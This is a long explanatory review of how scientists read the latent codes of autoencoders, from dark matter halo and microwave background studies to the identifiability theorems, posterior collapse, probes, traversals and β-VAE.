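Lucie-Smith, Peiris and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering the building blocks of dark matter halo density profiles*, gave a network a cube of 131 × 131 × 131 density values (more than two million numbers) around each simulated halo. The encoder compressed the cube into a code, which the decoder used to predict the density at any requested distance from the halo's center. Like SciNet, the network didn't have to reconstruct its input. Up to the halo's boundary, a code of two numbers was about as accurate as the standard formula. Predicting the profile out to twice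 that distance required three numbers, and adding a fourth made almost no difference.

To find out what the numbers meant, Lucie-Smith and colleagues measured the mutual information between each coordinate z and the density t at each distance:

MI(z, t) = ∫∫ p(z, t) log [p(z, t) / (p(z) p(t))] dz dt

Here p(z, t) is the probability density of the two values occurring together, and p(z) and p(t) are their separate densities. If z and t are independent, the fraction equals 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the mutual information is also 0. The mutual information increases as z determines t more precisely, even if the relationship is a curve. One coordinate was informative about the density throughout the inner halo, another about the region near the boundary, and another about the outskirts. In latent traversals, the coordinates likewise controlled the overall density, the shape of the profile inside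 the boundary, and its shape outside.

This use of mutual information doesn't require a list of known quantities. Lucie-Smith and colleagues contrast it with earlier work on starlight by Sedaghat and colleagues, who compared their code only with known properties of stars. Two coordinates resembled such properties, but four others that also carried information remained unexplained. For halos, comparing each coordinate with the profile itself at least showed which part of the halo it described.

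Lucie-Smith and colleagues say that the network discovered the splashback radius, the distance at which infalling matter reaches the far end of its first orbit. Astronomers already knew about this radius, but the network rediscovered it without any information about how the matter was moving.

The follow-up, *Explaining dark matter halo density profiles with neural networks* (Lucie-Smith, Peiris and Pontzen, 2023), compared the codes with each halo's growth history. The network was given only the final state of the halos, so it could not have learned these histories directly. The coordinate for overall density had a mutual information of 2.07 with the halo's present mass, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.99 if both quantities followed bell curves. The coordinate for the inner shape was related to the halo's early growth, which agreed with earlier research.

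The coordinate for the outer shape was related to how fast the halo had gained mass over roughly the last five billion years, which is about the time matter takes to cross a halo. Earlier studies had already connected recent growth with the position of the splashback radius. The new claim is that a single number, reflecting recent growth, is enough to describe the whole outer profile, whereas existing formulas need several.

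The comparison with growth histories is better evidence than a traversal alone because it uses information outside the training data. But the histories and the halos both came from simulations containing only dark matter. Mutual information also cannot establish that recent growth causes the outer shape.

*A deep learning model for the density profiles of subhaloes in IllustrisTNG* (2024) found that three numbers were again enough to describe the density profiles of subhaloes, smaller clumps inside larger halos, in a different set of simulations. This held both in a simulation with dark matter alone and in one that also included gas and stars, which makes it less likely that the count of three was an accident of the original simulations. The paper doesn't test the claim about recent growth.

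### A new coordinate for the early universe

The microwave background is light left over from the early universe. Its temperature varies slightly across the sky, and its power spectrum shows how strong these variations are at each angular scale. Cosmologists explain the spectrum with a standard model that has six adjustable parameters. Some add three more parameters for early dark energy, a hypothetical ingredient that would have made the young universe expand faster. It might resolve a disagreement between measurements of today's expansion rate.

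In *ΛCDM and early dark energy in latent space*, Piras, Herold and colleagues (2025) trained VAEs on spectra computed from the standard cosmological model and from a version with early dark energy. Each spectrum had nearly 2,500 values, but five code numbers were enough for the standard model and eight for the other, in each case one fewer than the model's number of parameters. Physicists would expect this because two of the standard parameters, the strength of the original ripples in density and the amount of later scattering that dimmed the light, have almost the same effect on the temperature spectrum at these scales.

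The length of the code also depends on how accurate the reconstructions have to be. Piras and colleagues lengthened the code until the reconstruction errors were well within the measurement errors of the Planck satellite, which measured the real spectrum. A more precise instrument might justify a longer code.

They used traversals and mutual information to match the coordinates to features that cosmologists already look for in the spectrum, such as the position and height of its peaks. One further coordinate responded only to early dark energy, and they describe it as a previously unknown way the spectrum can vary. They also fitted the code to Planck's measurements and got results consistent with earlier analyses, so the code works on real data as well as computed spectra. The early dark energy coordinate describes what early dark energy would do to the spectrum if the equations behind the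 training data were right, so it isn't evidence that early dark energy exists.

*Conditional variational autoencoders for cosmological model discrimination and anomaly detection* (2025) describes another network for the same kind of data, trained on temperature and polarisation spectra with realistic noise. Its code was less tidy, with each cosmological parameter spread over several coordinates. The paper attributes this to overlaps between the parameters' effects. A code can separate causes only if they affect the data differently. Piras and colleagues' coordinates also mix parameters, since most are named after features of the spectrum, and a feature such as the height of a peak depends on several parameters at once.

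### What would count as a discovery

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) sets two conditions for a model's result to count as a scientific discovery. Scientists must understand enough of how the model works to check the result, and they must be able to connect the result with existing knowledge. Otherwise, the result is "just a contextless list of numbers, fits, and measurements". The two unexplained coordinates of the double pendulum fail the second condition, no matter how well they predict.

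Five of the nine projects (counting the halo studies as one and the two video studies as one) recovered at least one known quantity: SciNet, the video program, the starlight network, the halo network and the work of Piras and colleagues. Seven, including SciNet if we count its codes for the qubits, left some or all of their coordinates without a clear meaning. Only the halo studies and Piras and colleagues made a new claim about nature or about a theory's predictions, and no different kind of evidence has yet confirmed either claim. Nine examples are too few to show how rare confirmed discoveries are across science, but recoveries should be common because researchers tend to test new methods on systems they already understand, where alone they can tell whether the answer is right.

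It may be possible to test the halo result against observations. Astronomers can estimate the density profile of real halos from how their gravity bends light, and new telescopes such as Euclid and Rubin should make these estimates much more detailed. Lucie-Smith and colleagues plan to turn their result into a method for inferring a halo's growth from its profile. If those inferences agreed with other signs of recent growth, such as traces of a collision between galaxy clusters, observations as well as simulations would support the claim about the outer profile.

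## Why do the coordinates of a latent code have no fixed meaning?

The double-pendulum program found different variables after every restart. This can happen with any autoencoder, because very different codes can lead to exactly the same copies. For a linear autoencoder, the codes can differ by any invertible matrix M. In a nonlinear one, any invertible function h can take the place of M, however curved it is. The new encoder computes f(x) and then applies h. The new decoder undoes h and then applies g. The copy is

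g(h⁻¹(h(f(x)))) = g(f(x))

The two networks produce the same output for every input, including inputs outside the training set. Their reconstruction errors are therefore always equal, and collecting more data doesn't help to choose between them.

### Axes, distances and clusters

Suppose a code for a set of photographs consists of the camera angle a and the brightness b, and h turns these into

u = a + b²,  v = b + u²

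Each new coordinate depends on both quantities. The decoder can still recover b as v − u² and then a as u − b², but a latent traversal of u now changes both the angle and the brightness.

Distances between codes are just as unreliable. If three cells have the codes 1, 3 and 4, the second cell is closer to the third than to the first. Cubing the codes gives 1, 27 and 64, which puts the second cell closer to the first. Clusters can also appear or disappear. If codes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, stretching the range from 0.49 to 0.51 a thousandfold produces two dense groups 20 units apart, with a few codes scattered between them.

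*Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from measurements of gene activity in cells. When a model was retrained from scratch, it produced similar clusters of cells, but their relative positions changed considerably. A biologist who inferred from a plot of the first model that two types of cell are closely related might have concluded the opposite from a plot of the retrained model.

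The clusters probably survived because a real network can't apply every h. It has a limited number of nodes, and the thousandfold stretch would need some very large weights. Gentler changes need fewer resources, and linear ones need no extra nodes if the code layer is linear, as it may be in Kramer's design. We can then mix the coordinates by multiplying the encoder's last weights by M and the decoder's first weights by M⁻¹, so it isn't surprising that Kramer's reactor features were mixtures of temperature and impurity.

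*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) gives a general rule for models that combine a decoder with a prior. The remaining ambiguity consists of the changes of code that the available decoders allow and that also leave the prior unchanged. With a linear decoder and a standard normal prior, these changes are only rotations and reflections. A flexible neural network allows far more changes, so the ambiguity depends much more on how many of them the prior rules out.

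### Why a fixed distribution is not enough

If the codes as a whole have to follow a standard normal distribution, cubing or stretching them is no longer possible, because either would change the distribution. Twisting them is still possible. In two dimensions, we can describe each code by its distance r from the origin and its angle θ, and then turn it by r radians:

(r, θ) → (r, θ + r)

The density of the standard normal distribution is proportional to e^(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the origin. It depends only on r, so all angles are equally likely at any given distance. The twist doesn't change r, and it keeps all angles equally likely at each distance. The twisted codes therefore have the same distribution as the original ones, and their coordinates are still independent.

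But the point (1, 0) moves to (0.54, 0.84), and (2, 0) moves to (−0.83, 1.82). The two points originally differed only in their first coordinate, and now they differ in both. The old first axis has become a pair of spirals. The distribution of the codes as a whole does not make some axes more likely than others. A VAE's loss also depends on the encoder's distribution for each input, however, and in practice this does make some axes more likely.

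In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) describe a similar twist for factors that fill a square evenly. It rotates each point in a disc inside the square about the disc's centre, by an angle that depends on the point's distance from the centre and falls smoothly to zero at the edge. The points still fill the square evenly, and those outside the disc don't move. Even someone who knew the true factors for every input outside the disc couldn't work out the factors inside it from the distribution alone. Repeating this with other discs gives a vast number of wrong codes that fit the data perfectly.

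### Hyvärinen and Pajunen's result

The same problem arises in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources s from measurements x = f(s), where the mixing function f is unknown. For example, two microphones may each record a different weighted sum of two voices, which makes f linear. When f is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, the sources' independence is enough to recover them, except for their order and scale.

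Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that this fails if f can be any nonlinear function, because there are then always infinitely many solutions that differ in more than order and scale. Their full 1999 paper is the usual reference for the result.

One way to construct false solutions goes back to the statistician Georges Darmois in 1952. As Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, it replaces the second of two measurements with

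g(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁)

If x₁ is height and x₂ is weight, this is a person's weight percentile among people of the same height, expressed as a proportion. At every height, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so height and percentile are independent. Together, they determine the person's weight.

A method that requires only that the hidden sources be independent could report height as one of them. It could equally well report weight, along with each person's height percentile among people of the same weight, or start from a combination such as body mass index. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd, because any measured variable could then pass as an independent component.

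Assumptions about the sources' distributions don't help identify them, because we can transform each component to have any distribution we like. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti find it curious that many VAEs assume Gaussian sources, since these can't be recovered even when the mixing is linear.

### The impossibility theorem for disentangled codes

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a related theorem about disentangled codes, in which each coordinate follows one factor of variation and ignores the others. They assume that there are at least two factors, and that these vary continuously and independently, so that their joint density is a product:

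p(z) = p₁(z₁) p₂(z₂) … p_d(z_d)

Under these assumptions, infinitely many invertible functions h turn the factors z into new factors with the same distribution, even though each new factor depends on every old one (∂hᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j).

The proof constructs such a function. The function replaces each factor with its percentile, and each percentile with the matching value of a standard normal distribution. It then rotates the result, which mixes the factors but doesn't change a standard normal distribution. Finally, it converts the values back to percentiles and the percentiles back to the original scales.

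Suppose there are two factors, each evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and the rotation is by 45 degrees. An input with factors (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0, 0) on the normal scale, stays there during the rotation and returns to (0.5, 0.5). An input with factors (0.84, 0.5) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71), and ends up at (0.76, 0.76). Changing only the first factor has changed both of the new ones. Any other angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees gives a different function that also mixes the two factors.

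Suppose that in one world the factors z produce the data, and in another the mixed factors h(z) produce them by a process that first undoes the mixing. Both worlds generate the same data with the same probabilities, so only intervening to change a single factor would reveal a difference. A method that receives only the data cannot distinguish the two worlds, even with infinite data, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* points out. If its code is disentangled in one world, it is thoroughly entangled in the other.

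The theorem doesn't cover discrete factors, such as which digit an MNIST image shows. It also doesn't cover factors that depend on each other, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for those.

A more important limit is that the theorem allows any process to have produced the data. It rules out a method that works for every possible data set, but a method could still work for the data sets we have. A decoder that makes pictures from tangled blends of camera angle and brightness would probably have to be more complicated than one that makes them from the two quantities themselves. If training tends to find simpler decoders, it may arrive at the right code unaided. Locatello and colleagues accept this possibility. They conclude that a method must favour some codes over others, and that the codes it favours must match the way the data arose. They then tested in a large experiment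 whether existing methods do this.

*Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (Ong, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that training can avoid a mixture that the mathematics allows. The paper studies factors where one influences another, such as the angle of a pendulum and the position of its shadow. Suppose the second factor is s₂ = q(s₁) + n, for some function q and independent noise n. An encoder could output s₁ and s₂ − q(s₁), which is just n. These two numbers are independent and contain all the information, but the code no longer shows the influence of one factor on the other.

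The training objective that Ong and colleagues used doesn't exclude this code, but in their experiments the network still tended to recover the causal structure. They worked with simulated scenes, so it is unclear how often training would recover that structure from real photographs.

### What is fixed when the code is a single number

The impossibility theorem needs at least two factors because h has much less freedom when the code is a single number. A continuous invertible function of one number either always rises or always falls, so it can stretch or reverse the scale but can't otherwise reorder the codes. This is why the copies in Kramer's network determined the order of the points but not their spacing, and the network could represent the angle on an uneven scale. With two or more code numbers, h can also change the order of the points along each coordinate.

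In *Limitations of nonlinear PCA as performed with generic neural networks*, Malthouse (1998) analysed Kramer's network geometrically. The decoder defines a curve or surface through the data, and the encoder gives each data point a position on it, called its score. Malthouse examined how far the scores are determined and therefore what we can learn from them. He also showed that the network has several limitations because its encoder is continuous, which means that a small change in the input can't make the score jump.

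A single score cannot fully represent a closed loop such as Kramer's circle. If we follow a point once round the circle, its score must end where it began. On the way, the score passes through every value between its lowest and highest at least twice, once going up and once coming down. Different points therefore share a score, so no decoder can reconstruct them all.

In practice, the network can make the score return through its whole range within a short arc. The network copies points in this arc badly, but there may be no training points there to reveal the error. Kramer's 100 points were 3.6 degrees apart on average, and some gaps must have been wider. The position of this break is arbitrary, and neighbouring points on either side of it get scores at opposite ends of the range. A code of two numbers constrained to lie on a circle would avoid the break, but the designer would have to suspect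 in advance that the data form a loop.

Malthouse showed that the network can't model a curve that crosses itself, because the crossing point would need two scores and the encoder can give it only one. Reconstructions can also be worse than necessary on a curve that doesn't cross itself, such as a horseshoe. Midway between the arms, a tiny nudge to a point can switch the nearest part of the curve from one arm to the other, but a continuous encoder can't jump from one arm's scores to the other's. Some points near the middle therefore get reconstructions that are further away than the nearest point on the curve.

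### Measuring distance through the decoder

Changing the code doesn't change the copies, so a distance that we calculate from the copies won't change either. *Geometric Autoencoders* (2023) argues that to interpret a code faithfully, we need to know how its distances and angles look after decoding. For a small step dz in the code, the decoder's output changes by approximately J dz. Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output number changes with each code number. The squared length of this change is

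‖J dz‖² = dzᵀ(JᵀJ)dz

The matrix JᵀJ, called the pullback metric, generally varies from one code to another, because the same step can barely change the output at one code and change it a lot at another. Adding up the decoded lengths of many small steps along a path gives the length of the decoded path. The geodesic distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path between them, measured after decoding.

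Kramer's circle has a radius of 0.8, so two points a quarter of a turn apart have a geodesic distance of 0.8 × π/2, or about 1.26, if the break isn't between them. A straight line between the points is only 1.13 long, but it leaves the circle. Stretching part of the code's scale doesn't change the geodesic distance, because the output then changes more slowly for each unit of code. But neighbours on either side of the break have a geodesic distance of nearly 5.03, the whole circumference.

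Syrota and colleagues prove that geodesic distances, angles and volumes are the same for any two models that give the data the same distribution. The proof requires that the decoders are smooth and produce the same surface, that different codes give different outputs, and that every small step in the code has some effect on the output. Straight-line distances between codes are guaranteed to match only if the surface has no curvature of its own, like a sheet of paper bent but not stretched.

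To test this, they trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test pictures in each. Relative to their average size, geodesic distances varied less from model to model than straight-line distances, for both handwritten digits and photographs of faces. The face model was an ordinary VAE, which doesn't guarantee that different codes give different outputs, so the method may work even where the proof doesn't apply. Geodesic distances still varied somewhat, presumably because no two trained networks learn exactly the same surface.

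The method also requires a way to measure differences between outputs. Syrota and colleagues argue that this is usually easy because most data come with units. That is less convincing for pictures, because when we compare them pixel by pixel, a face may be further from a slightly shifted copy of itself than from another person's face in the original position. Finding the shortest path takes much more computation than subtracting one code from another.

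The following table shows which kinds of statement remain true after a continuous, invertible change of code:

| Statement about a code | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| The data need three coordinates | Yes |
| The code contains enough information to predict the temperature | Yes, but the prediction may need a more complicated formula |
| In a one-number code, B lies between A and C | Yes |
| A is closer to B than to C | Only if we measure through the decoder |
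| This picture is halfway between those two | Only if we measure along the shortest decoded path |
| The second coordinate is the brightness | No |
| The first two coordinates are uncorrelated | No |

According to Syrota and colleagues, scientists who use these models rarely give meanings to individual coordinates, so reliable distances may be all they need. For example, a biologist could use the distances to compare cell types. But the pullback metric doesn't single out any set of axes, so it wouldn't help an engineer find the temperature in Kramer's reactor code.

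## What else hides the meaning of a code, and how far do the usual reading tools help?

Even if an extra assumption singled out one set of axes, so that every training run produced the same code, that code could still be hard to read. The training objective doesn't reward a network for giving each concept its own coordinate or for representing the concepts people care about.

### Concepts without a coordinate or formula of their own

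In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) trained a VAE with 24 coordinates on 3D-Shapes, a set of computer-generated pictures of an object in a coloured room. The floor has one of ten hues, which the network represented with two coordinates, 16 and 22. Plotting one against the other gave ten clusters, one for each hue. Using two coordinates is reasonable because hues form a loop, like Kramer's circle, and a single coordinate would have to break the loop. But someone who looked only at coordinate 16 would struggle to say what it stood for.

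Features are sometimes spread across coordinates without such a good reason. Way, Zietz and colleagues (2020), in *Compressing gene expression data using multiple latent space dimensionalities learns complementary biological representations*, compressed measurements of gene activity with autoencoders and several linear methods. Many genes differ in activity between men and women, but no method gathered all of them into one coordinate. The coordinate that best separated the sexes in normal tissue came from a linear method and depended almost entirely on three genes on the Y chromosome, so calling it "sex" would overstate what it contains.

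Even when a coordinate follows a single concept, the encoder may have no short formula for it. The angle of a point on Kramer's circle is arctan(y₁/y₂), adjusted for the quadrant. Kramer's four-node encoder instead adds up four S-curves, using 17 adjustable numbers, and none of the curves means anything by itself.

### What the loss rewards

Squared error treats all pixels alike, so a large, dull change in a picture can matter more than a small, important one. For example, a set of street scenes of 64 × 64 pixels might have an overall brightness either 0.1 above or 0.1 below average. Ignoring the brightness adds 4,096 × 0.1², or about 41, to the squared error of each picture. The scenes also contain a warning lamp of nine pixels, which is more important to a driver than the brightness and is black (0) half the time and white (1) otherwise. An autoencoder that ignores the lamp minimises its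 error by painting it grey (0.5), which adds only 9 × 0.5², or about 2. If the code has room for only one number, training will therefore favour the brightness over the lamp.

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) measured this effect in real photographs. They used PCA to sort the directions in which the pixels varied, from most variance to least. A classifier trained on only the top directions, which held 90% of the variance, recognised 45% of the test pictures. One trained on only the bottom directions, which held 20% of the variance, recognised 55%. The two sets overlap, so their shares add up to more than 100%. This result is plausible, since broad areas of light and colour account for most of the variance in a photograph, while the edges and textures that distinguish objects account for little.

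These classifiers worked on filtered pictures rather than codes, but Balestriero and LeCun also found that autoencoders learn the high-variance directions first. They learn the details useful for recognition last, long after the copies have started to look good. In one comparison, networks with the same reconstruction error had recognition rates from 50% to almost 90%, so a low error doesn't guarantee that a code contains what its user needs.

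The mismatch was much smaller for pictures without backgrounds. It also depends on what the user wants to know, since someone studying the lighting in the photographs might want the features that are useless for naming objects.

### Coordinates that a VAE leaves unused

Some coordinates of a VAE's code can also carry no information about the input, a problem called posterior collapse. For example, suppose the data vary along one direction with variance v, and the decoder outputs wz plus noise of fixed variance s². Under the prior, z has variance 1, so the model's outputs have variance w² + s². This matches the data if w² = v − s². But if s² is greater than v, the noise alone varies more than the data, and the best choice is w = 0. The output then doesn't depend on z, so minimizing the KL term sets μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input.

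*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a matching condition for the whole code, which collapses when the decoder's variance exceeds the data's variance along the first PCA direction. More often, only some coordinates collapse. According to *λ-VAE* (2026), the KL term pushes coordinates with a weak signal towards σ = 1 but leaves those with a strong signal active.

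In *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) describe a VAE for handwritten digits that used all its coordinates when it had ten. When they gave it 128, all but about 11 collapsed. Anyone naming all 128 would therefore spend most of their time on collapsed coordinates, but these are easy to spot. The usual test counts a coordinate as active if its mean μ has a variance of more than 0.01 across the data. Clapham and colleagues compared this with a test based on entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and the two agreed on more than 99% of coordinates.

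A stronger KL term makes more coordinates collapse, and Clapham and colleagues warn that this can suppress real factors of variation as well as noise. The decoder then has no coordinate that controls a suppressed factor, so even careful interpretation will not find one.

### How the length of the code changes what it contains

Way and colleagues trained 4,200 models, with codes of 2 to 200 numbers, and compared their coordinates with lists of genes typical of particular cells and processes. In a VAE with two coordinates, trained on normal human tissue, the best matches included muscle, skin and nerve cells. Adding a third coordinate produced a match with neutrophils, a common type of white blood cell. This match was strongest in a VAE with 14 coordinates and went up and down at other lengths.

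When Way and colleagues applied the 14-number model to data from a separate experiment, the neutrophil feature clearly distinguished leukaemia cells treated to turn into neutrophils from untreated ones, so it was not just an accident of training. But a biologist who had trained only the two-number VAE would probably have missed the feature.

Short codes were often enough to identify a patient's type of cancer, but predicting which genes had mutated took longer ones. Way and colleagues recommend training models with many different code lengths and combining their features. This finds more biology but leaves more coordinates to interpret, with 30,850 features from each of their three data sets.

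### Latent traversals

Latent traversals are the most direct way to see what a coordinate does. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023), moving one coordinate of a model trained on lemon photographs from −3.75 to 3.64 changed the zoom of the picture. A person can see at once that a classifier relying on this coordinate would not be judging the quality of the fruit.

A traversal shows what the decoder does around one starting code. The same change may affect another picture differently, and it may produce a code unlike any the decoder received in training. Suppose a network represents an angle by two numbers that lie on a circle of radius 1. Starting from (1, 0), a traversal of the second coordinate reaches (1, 1), well outside the circle. Training never determined what the decoder should do there, so the output may be meaningless.

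Leeb and colleagues check for this by decoding the changed code and encoding the result:

h(z) = f(g(z))

If h maps (1, 1) to (0.71, 0.71), then raising the second coordinate has lowered the first. This suggests that the two coordinates belong together and should be changed together. The test needs no labels, but it relies on the encoder accurately encoding the decoder's outputs.

Leeb and colleagues also trained a VAE with two-coordinate codes on points from a double helix, two strands that wind around each other. They took two codes and decoded points along the straight line between them. The output jumped from one strand to the other twice. Decoding along a path that stayed close to the codes of real data gave a much more sensible sequence.

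*Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) calls such empty regions "dead zones" and notes that designers often make codes longer than necessary, which leaves more empty space. The paper suggests starting from the codes of real examples that the network did not see in training, and staying close to them. The type of autoencoder may matter too. *Latent Space Characterization of Autoencoder Variants* (Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri, 2025) finds that VAEs have smooth latent spaces, but convolutional autoencoders (often used for images) and denoising autoencoders do not. Small steps should therefore be safer in a VAE, although the double helix shows that large ones can still go wrong.

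### Correlation and mutual information

If some of the factors are known, a researcher can check which coordinates vary with them. Correlation is quick to compute but can miss curved relationships. For example, if a factor t is distributed symmetrically around zero, a coordinate equal to t² has zero correlation with it. Mutual information detects this relationship but needs more data to estimate. Both measures can show that a coordinate and a factor are related, but not that changing the coordinate changes the factor in the decoder's output.

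In the VAE trained on coloured rooms, for example, coordinate 4 was related to the size of the object, and a standard score based on prediction reflected this. But when Leeb and colleagues changed individual coordinates, coordinate 20 mainly controlled the size, so labelling coordinate 4 "size" would have misled anyone using it to edit pictures. Changing coordinate 20 also affected coordinate 4 after re-encoding, but not vice versa.

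Correlation also ignores scale. Dividing a coordinate by a thousand leaves all its correlations unchanged, even though the signal may then be too small for the decoder to distinguish from the noise. Clapham and colleagues found that the means of collapsed coordinates had average correlations of about 0.2 with other coordinates, compared with less than 0.05 among active ones. Someone looking for strong relationships could therefore easily study the coordinates that the decoder uses least. One remedy is to compute correlations from the noisy codes that the decoder receives, rather than from the means.

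Different tools can also give different impressions of the same model. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) compared a plain VAE with one that was given extra information about the factors in a set of scientific images. Both codes looked mixed in scatterplots of coordinates against factors, but in traversals, three of the second model's coordinates lined up well with three of the factors.

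### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict a known quantity from the code. It can succeed even if no single coordinate is readable. Suppose a chemical reactor's temperature t and impurity n are measured relative to their averages, and the code is

z₁ = t + 3n,  z₂ = t − 3n

Here are three batches:

| Batch | t | n | z₁ | z₂ | ½z₁ + ½z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
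| B | −1 | 1 | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −4 | 2 | −1 |

Batch A is hot and batch B is cold, but they have the same z₁. Batches A and C also differ in temperature but have the same z₂. If t and n vary independently and by equal amounts, each coordinate has a correlation of only 0.32 with the temperature, so each explains a tenth of the temperature's variance. A linear probe that weights each coordinate by ½ still recovers the temperature exactly, because the impurity cancels out.

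The probe shows that the code contains the temperature, but not that the network represents temperature as a separate quantity, because the probe's weights were fitted to labelled temperatures. Without those labels, nobody would know to look at ½z₁ + ½z₂.

Clapham and colleagues report a more extreme case with dSprites, a set of pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts. Their VAE had 128 coordinates, of which 118 collapsed. A probe using the means of all 118 identified the shape 53.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The best individual coordinate reached only 39.3%, and most did no better than chance.

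The decoder could hardly have used this information. In a collapsed coordinate, the means for different shapes differ by only about 0.01, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 1. When Clapham and colleagues gave probes the noisy codes instead of the means, accuracy on the collapsed coordinates fell to chance. A probe can therefore succeed by using small differences in the encoder's output that barely affect the decoded picture. To check whether the decoder uses a quantity, a researcher can change the code in the probe's direction and see whether the quantity changes in the output.

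Results also depend on the probe. Researchers often penalise large weights to prevent overfitting, but the probe can then miss a faint signal, which needs large weights to detect. In one of the models that Clapham and colleagues studied, rescaling the coordinates to equal size raised the probe's accuracy by 20.7 percentage points. With a weaker penalty, the gap between the original and rescaled coordinates shrank to 0.4 points. A more powerful probe can make a code seem easier to read than it is. A deep network can identify the digit in an MNIST picture from the raw pixels, so if it succeeds with a code, the code may still be no easier to read than the pixels were.

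### Two-dimensional plots

Plots can reveal patterns that nobody thought to test for. The ten clusters of floor hues are easy to see once coordinates 16 and 22 are plotted against each other. But 24 coordinates can be paired in 276 ways, so it helps to know which pairs to plot. Leeb and colleagues used their re-encoding test to find pairs of coordinates that affected each other.

If the code has only two numbers, one plot shows all of it, but the sizes of regions can be misleading. A small patch of the plot changes in area by a factor of

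√det(JᵀJ)

when the decoder maps it to the data, where J is the table of rates of change used to measure distances through the decoder. Two clusters may cover equal areas on the page while one of them decodes to a region four times as large. A biologist might then wrongly conclude that the two groups of cells are equally varied.

*Geometric Autoencoders* provides ways to display this distortion and a training penalty that encourages the decoder to preserve relative areas. Distances can still be distorted when areas are preserved. For example, a square can become a long, thin rectangle with the same area, which moves some points farther apart and others closer together.

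### Fitting a formula to a trained coordinate

Traversals leave the naming to a human observer, and correlations and probes need a list of candidate quantities. Symbolic search avoids both by trying out many formulas automatically. Patel and Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, assume that a coordinate f is a distorted version of a readable concept g:

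f(x) = φ(g(x))

The distortion φ is unknown but invertible. The gradient of a function, written ∇, lists how fast it changes with each input number. By the chain rule,

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) ∇g(x)

The factor φ′ is a single number, so the gradients of f and g lie along the same line. For example, the energy of a weight on a spring is proportional to x² + v², where x is its position and v its velocity in suitable units. If a network computes (x² + v²)³ instead, its gradient at x = 3, v = 4 is much longer but still points in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The search is for a short formula whose gradient matches the network's direction at every data point, without working out φ.

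Patel and Wetzel tested the method on 12 problems, including the energy and angular momentum of moving particles. It recovered the correct formula in all of them, apart from differences of sign and scale and some small approximations. In one case, the term 2e^(x+1) came out as e^(x+1.684), where the exact exponent is x + 1.693. Some networks at first learned only a polynomial approximation to the right quantity, and Patel and Wetzel corrected this by widening the range of the training data.

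These tests were easier than a real discovery would be. The search returns several formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate, and Patel and Wetzel picked the one closest to the known answer. They note that the right formula often came where the error dropped most sharply, which could guide the choice when the answer is unknown. The inputs also had at most 16 numbers, each with a clear meaning. A formula in terms of thousands of pixels might be no easier to understand than the network.

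The networks were not autoencoders either, but Siamese networks, which learn to tell whether two measurements belong together (for example, because they come from the same moving particle). Each had a single code number. In an autoencoder with several code numbers, the method could work perfectly and still return a mixture. If one of them equals a + b², where a is the camera angle and b the brightness, then a + b² is the right formula, but it doesn't match any concept a photographer would recognise.

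Patel and Wetzel also suspect that published successes make codes look more readable than they are. Standard tools can find a concept that a network represents almost linearly, which gives researchers something to report, but the tools fail when the representation is strongly curved, and those failures may never be published.

### Are autoencoders interpretable?

Researchers disagree about whether autoencoders are opaque. In their 2025 review, Wetzel and colleagues rate common methods in physics for interpretability on a scale of 1 to 5. Autoencoders get 2 in the text but 3 in a chart, while ordinary neural networks get 1 and PCA gets 5. They take interpreting a model to mean translating what it has learned into language that humans can understand. They say that an autoencoder's code can reveal structure in the data but may be hard to interpret directly without additional constraints.

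Vinuesa and colleagues count autoencoders among the most important tools of explainable AI, but they are more concerned with simplicity. In their view, a short code isolates the essential quantities of a system. Several of the uses they describe also add a constraint, such as a simple equation for how the code changes over time, so they are often praising something more readable than the plain autoencoder that Wetzel and colleagues rated.

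The two groups also use "interpretability" differently. Gambhir and colleagues suggest reserving it for understanding how a model is built and reaches its output, and using "explainability" for connecting the model with existing knowledge of the subject. Translating a code into human concepts is mostly explainability, while having only a few coordinates is a matter of structure. But Wetzel and colleagues do not keep to one meaning in their ratings. They give PCA full marks for its clear mathematical framework, which is also structural. If they judged PCA by whether its components have recognisable meanings, it would probably lose marks too.

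A short code leaves fewer coordinates to examine, but shortness alone does not make them interpretable. The low rating seems fair if the goal is to know what each number in a plain autoencoder's code means.

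## Does training for disentangled codes make them readable?

Several methods change the VAE's training objective in the hope that each coordinate will follow one factor of variation. The impossibility theorem leaves open whether these methods succeed on the datasets people use.

### A heavier KL term

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, introduced the best known of these methods. They multiply the KL term of the VAE by a number β:

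E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

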